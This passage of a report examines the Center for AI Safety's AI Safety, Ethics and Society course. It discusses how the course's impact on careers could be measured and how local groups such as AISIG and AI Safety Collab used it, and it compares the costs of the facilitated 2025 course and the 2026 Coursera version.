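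Thomas-Walters makes a similar point about an earlier MATS survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such motivated people may well have found another way into the field. CAIS announced no stipend for its newer course, so presumably everyone joined unpaid. But five hours a week is a much smaller commitment than a full-time fellowship, and some participants may have been only mildly curious.

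People who left the field, or never entered it, are also less likely to appear in any list of alumni. Such gaps can greatly affect estimates, as they did in an outside assessment that AI Safety Camp, where teams carry out research projects, commissioned from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) gives 7.9% as the most reasonable estimate of the share of participants who became safety researchers because of the camp. The figure would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, if nobody who ignored the survey had become a safety researcher because of the camp.

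A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, is more confident. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the grantmaker cites surveys and many conversations to argue that past programs had large and predictable effects on people who now work in the field. This is some evidence that programs matter, since people often know what changed their plans. But surveying people who stayed in the field can't show how many others took the same programs and did something else.

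Even if the course led someone to a job, the employer might have hired an equally good person without it. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. None of the 17 programs has published this kind of evidence.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes a fairly cheap study that would compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, because small differences in application scores are mostly noise. After 18 months, researchers would check public records to see how many in each group worked full time on AI safety. CAIS could adapt this study if it scored its applications and turned some people away.

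The accepted group would have to include everyone who got a place, even those who dropped out after a week. Otherwise CAIS would compare its most persistent participants with all the rejected applicants. It should also publish its definition of success before looking at the data, and whoever judges the applicants' careers should not know who was accepted. Past applicants did not apply in order to be studied, so CAIS might need their consent.

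If 20 of 100 accepted applicants and 14 of 100 rejected ones worked in AI safety after 18 months (both numbers are invented), the estimated effect would be six percentage points. A list of alumni would show all 20 as successes. The rejected applicants could still read the textbook or take another course. The comparison should include these alternatives, because the accepted applicants would also have had them if CAIS had never run the course.

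The main difficulty is numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* ≈ 7.8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of accepted and rejected applicants who end up in AI safety. If the course raised the share from 10% to 20%, about 200 people in each group would be enough. If it raised the share only to 15%, still a good result for an evening course, CAIS would need about 680 in each. The whole first cohort had 240 people, most of them presumably far from the cutoff. Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programs for this reason, although the result would then be less informative about any one of them.

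An organizer from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that the study would focus on the wrong people. In the organizer's experience, the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and they are rarely near the cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and the study would show only whether CAIS should offer a few more places, not whether the course is worth running.

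CAIS may have accepted nearly everyone, which would leave too few rejected applicants to study. It could instead fill the last places in a cohort by lottery and offer those who miss out a place in the next one. The 2025 cohorts started only about four months apart, so these applicants would have to wait longer than that for the comparison to be of much use.

Ryan Kidd of MATS raised a different objection to measuring only whether people enter the field. MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and in an earlier survey 10% of its alumni said the program had brought forward a publication by more than six months. The same study could measure how much sooner people enter the field by recording when each person started their first job in it.

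### People who keep their jobs

A count of career changes would miss a civil servant who took the course, stayed in the same job and wrote stricter rules for how a ministry buys AI systems. By 2025 CAIS was recruiting experts to apply their existing skills to AI safety, so this is the kind of participant it wanted. Experienced people may also be more valuable than another junior researcher. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who found the field short of senior mentors and managers and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026.

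This is a good reason not to judge the course by job titles alone, but it doesn't show that participants changed how they work. Thomas-Walters concedes that learning is harder to measure when it doesn't affect a person's career. CAIS could ask applicants which decisions about AI they expect to face at work, then ask accepted and rejected applicants a year later what they decided and why. People readily say that a course influenced them, so CAIS should also ask for evidence it can check, such as a memo, a purchasing rule or a new safety test.

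## Use by student groups and the Coursera version

People can take the course without joining a CAIS cohort. The textbook and its teaching materials are free online, so a student group can teach from them. A volunteer could assign one chapter a week for eight weeks and use the website's review questions to check that participants did the reading. The group would have to find its own participants and facilitators, and someone to read the projects.

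ENAIS runs AI Safety Collab, a program for local groups that want to run courses. It asks organizers to adapt an application form, advertise the course locally and talk individually with engaged participants once it ends. Organizers don't have to write any teaching material. Ideally, they also bring enough facilitators for their own members, though ENAIS tries to fill any gaps. A partner called Amplify will run an online advertising campaign for free, but the group has to pay for the ads.

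### Groningen

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) announced in *Courses* that it would teach AI Safety, Ethics and Society to students in Groningen, the Netherlands, in block 2A of the 2024–25 academic year. That block normally starts in February, so the course would have overlapped with CAIS's own spring cohort. AISIG runs its courses independently of the University of Groningen.

Over the previous two years, AISIG had taught more than 40 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, with AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory curriculum from BlueDot Impact. It switched to the CAIS course for its broader scope. Besides how to control AI systems and give them the right goals, the new course covered malicious use, accidents during development and "enfeeblement", in which people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it. AISIG gave these reasons in an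 advertisement, so it had little reason to mention any drawbacks. It invited its former students to take the new course too.

AISIG planned two cohorts of the course, one technical and one on governance, because most of its students had a background in either a technical subject or law. The technical cohort had extra sessions on complex systems, adversarial attacks and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers). The governance cohort spent more time on case studies of regulatory, legal and social problems. Students in each cohort learned some of the other's material, and could choose the cohort outside their own field.

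This arrangement lets a law student spend more time on regulation and skip a session on how neural networks work. But it also makes the members of each group more alike, so they are less likely to challenge the textbook from different perspectives.

AISIG expected students to read for two to four hours a week and spend another two hours in discussions or interactive tutorials. That was realistic for one chapter a week, as long as the extra sessions did not add much reading.

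AISIG's students would finish with a project and get feedback on it from their facilitators. CAIS has not said that its own participants received such feedback. AISIG also promised a question-and-answer session and networking event with AI safety experts, and a certificate. Everyone met in person in the same city, so AISIG did not have to arrange groups across time zones.

AISIG selected students by application, looking for commitment and diverse perspectives. It has not published how many enrolled or finished, and its announcement does not confirm that the course ran as planned. It is also unclear whether CAIS counts students in such courses among the "1000+" people it says it has trained.

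### AI Safety Collab

The CAIS curriculum could have reached many more local groups through AI Safety Collab. In *AI Safety Collab 2025* (January 7, 2025), Evander H., gergo and ENAIS asked organizers and facilitators for feedback on a run planned for March to May. They listed three options for the material: the CAIS curriculum, BlueDot's materials, or the AI Safety Atlas, another free online textbook.

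Evander H. and colleagues planned eight weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten people, followed by an optional four-week project competition. They were still collecting preferences and promised a final outline by mid-February. CAIS divided its own 2025 courses between reading and projects in about the same way, so a group that chose the CAIS curriculum would have needed few changes to the schedule. It is unclear whether any group used the CAIS material that spring.

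For the next run, from August 4 to October 27, 2025, ENAIS offered only a technical track using the AI Safety Atlas and a governance track using BlueDot's materials. The CAIS curriculum was no longer an option, and ENAIS gave no reason in its announcement.

### Other local courses

No other university group appears to have published a plan for teaching the full course. At least one AI safety group recommends the textbook on its website, alongside courses from BlueDot and others, but may not teach from it. Some groups and lecturers may use single chapters without announcing it. Such use is hard to count because the book is free online, so nobody has to order copies or ask CAIS for access.

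Local groups can also choose shorter courses. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, for example, uses BlueDot's curriculum and runs on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. One facilitator meets 10 to 12 people in person for three hours each week. The materials are in English, but discussions can be in French if enough participants want this. AI Safety Montréal is looking for much the same people as CAIS was in 2025, including professionals who wonder whether their experience could be useful in AI safety.

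The Montréal course takes about 25 hours, compared with 60 for CAIS's 2025 courses. It leaves much less time for ethics or game theory, but it is easier to find a volunteer for five evenings than for eight or more. A group could also shorten the CAIS course by teaching only some of the chapters.

### The Coursera course

In October 2026, CAIS announced its own shorter version, Introduction to AI Safety, on the online course platform Coursera. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described the course as new and free in *AISN #83*, the October 13 issue of the CAIS newsletter. It may have opened a little before that date.

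On the textbook's website, Hendrycks calls the Coursera version an "abridged and updated version" of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing AI. Hendrycks does not say there how many hours the course takes, whether it has graded tests or how many people have enrolled. Early ratings would not mean much, because the course had been public for only about two months by the start of December.

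The three modules correspond most closely to the textbook's chapters on AI fundamentals, catastrophic risks and governance, which fill a third of the book (161 of 488 pages). The rest of the book has no module of its own, though Hendrycks may have included parts of it. For instance, competition between companies would fit under either risks or governance.

A learner who takes only the Coursera course may miss some of what made the original course unusual. In its 2024 announcement, the Center for AI Safety argued that AI companies need a strong safety culture so that they don't put profit first. A short course can cover that idea, but would have little time for the hazard analysis and accident models behind it. The new title also omits "Ethics, and Society".

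The order of topics suits some learners better, though. An official interested in regulation reaches it in the third module, without first reading seven chapters. The updated material also matters, since AI has changed a great deal since CAIS published the textbook in 2024. In the newsletter issue that announced the course, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that six American AI companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices two weeks earlier. The printed book can't cover the accord, but CAIS could quickly add it to an online module.

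### What each version offers and costs

The table compares CAIS's facilitated course, as it ran in 2025, with the Coursera course.

| | Facilitated course, 2025 | Coursera course, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | The textbook's eight chapters | An abridged, updated version in three modules |
| Start | Fixed dates, after an application | Any time |
| Time | About 5 hours a week for 12 weeks | Not given on the textbook's website |
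| Discussion | Small groups with a facilitator | No group or facilitator |
| Project | Last four weeks | None announced |
| Price to the learner | Free | Free |
| Cost of another learner to the provider | Roughly $50 to $100, if facilitators are paid | Almost nothing |

CAIS has not published its costs, so the figure of $50 to $100 per participant is an estimate. It again assumes two hours of a facilitator's time a week at $30 an hour, or $480 per group over eight weeks. That is $96 per person in a group of five, $60 in a group of eight and $48 in a group of ten.

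The cost rises in steps. Another participant costs almost nothing if a group has a free seat, but once every group is full, the next participant requires a new group, which costs another $480, and CAIS has to find someone to lead it. The organizers of the *Better Futures Fellowship* report having trained 173 facilitators for more than 1,000 participants over 11 earlier courses, or about one for every six participants. At that ratio, CAIS would have needed about 40 facilitators for its first cohort of 240. Some of the 173 may have led groups in several courses, in which case each course had more facilitators per participant than this ratio suggests.

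Recruiting participants and forming groups can take more time than leading discussions. AIS Collab Germany's organizers spent about six hours for each person who attended in summer 2024. At $30 an hour, that would add $180 per participant, though a larger program could spread some of the work over more people.

Local groups move these costs away from CAIS but don't reduce them much. If AISIG finds its own students and facilitators, another student in Groningen costs CAIS nothing. But CAIS gives up control over who teaches the course and what they leave out, and may never find out how many people took it.

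A self-paced course has the opposite problem, because CAIS has to pay for the recordings and exercises before anyone enrolls. Suppose the Coursera course cost $50,000 to make (an invented figure) and 6.8% of registrants finish, the average in Jordan's early count of MOOCs. The cost per finisher would be $735 with 1,000 registrations and $74 with 10,000.

If half of the participants in the facilitated course finish, its cost of $60 per participant becomes $120 per finisher. The Coursera course would then be cheaper per finisher once about 6,100 people had registered. Including $180 per participant for organizers' time raises the facilitated course's cost to $480 per finisher, and the Coursera course would then need only about 1,500 registrations to be cheaper. Coursera courses can attract that many people, so the self-paced version will probably cost less per finisher.

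People who finish the short introduction have worked through it alone, while those who finish the longer course have spent about three months reading a long textbook, defending their opinions in front of others and producing a project. For an economist who wants to start doing research on AI, the project could easily be worth the extra time. Someone who only wants to follow the news about AI policy doesn't need it, and would take up a place in a discussion group that the economist could use.

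The Coursera course also suits people who can't commit to a fixed weekly time, or who hear about the facilitated course after applications close. They can take it first and apply for a facilitated course later if they are still interested. Friends or colleagues could take it together and meet on three evenings, one after each module, which would give them some of the benefit of a discussion group.

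### Whether Coursera replaced the facilitated course

CAIS has not said that the Coursera course replaces the facilitated one. It has given no dates for a new cohort, so it may have ended the facilitated course or may not have scheduled the next run.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The last known cohort, for which Edson recruited, was due to end more than eight months before CAIS announced the Coursera course. If CAIS had kept its 2025 pace, it would have started new cohorts around March and July 2026, but it appears to have run neither. CAIS may have stopped running cohorts because it was already working on the Coursera version, or because it lacked money, staff or facilitators.

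At the start of December 2026, the Coursera course is the only version CAIS is known to offer, but it is too early to call it a permanent replacement. Anyone who wants a discussion group now has to join another organization's course or find a few people to read the textbook with.
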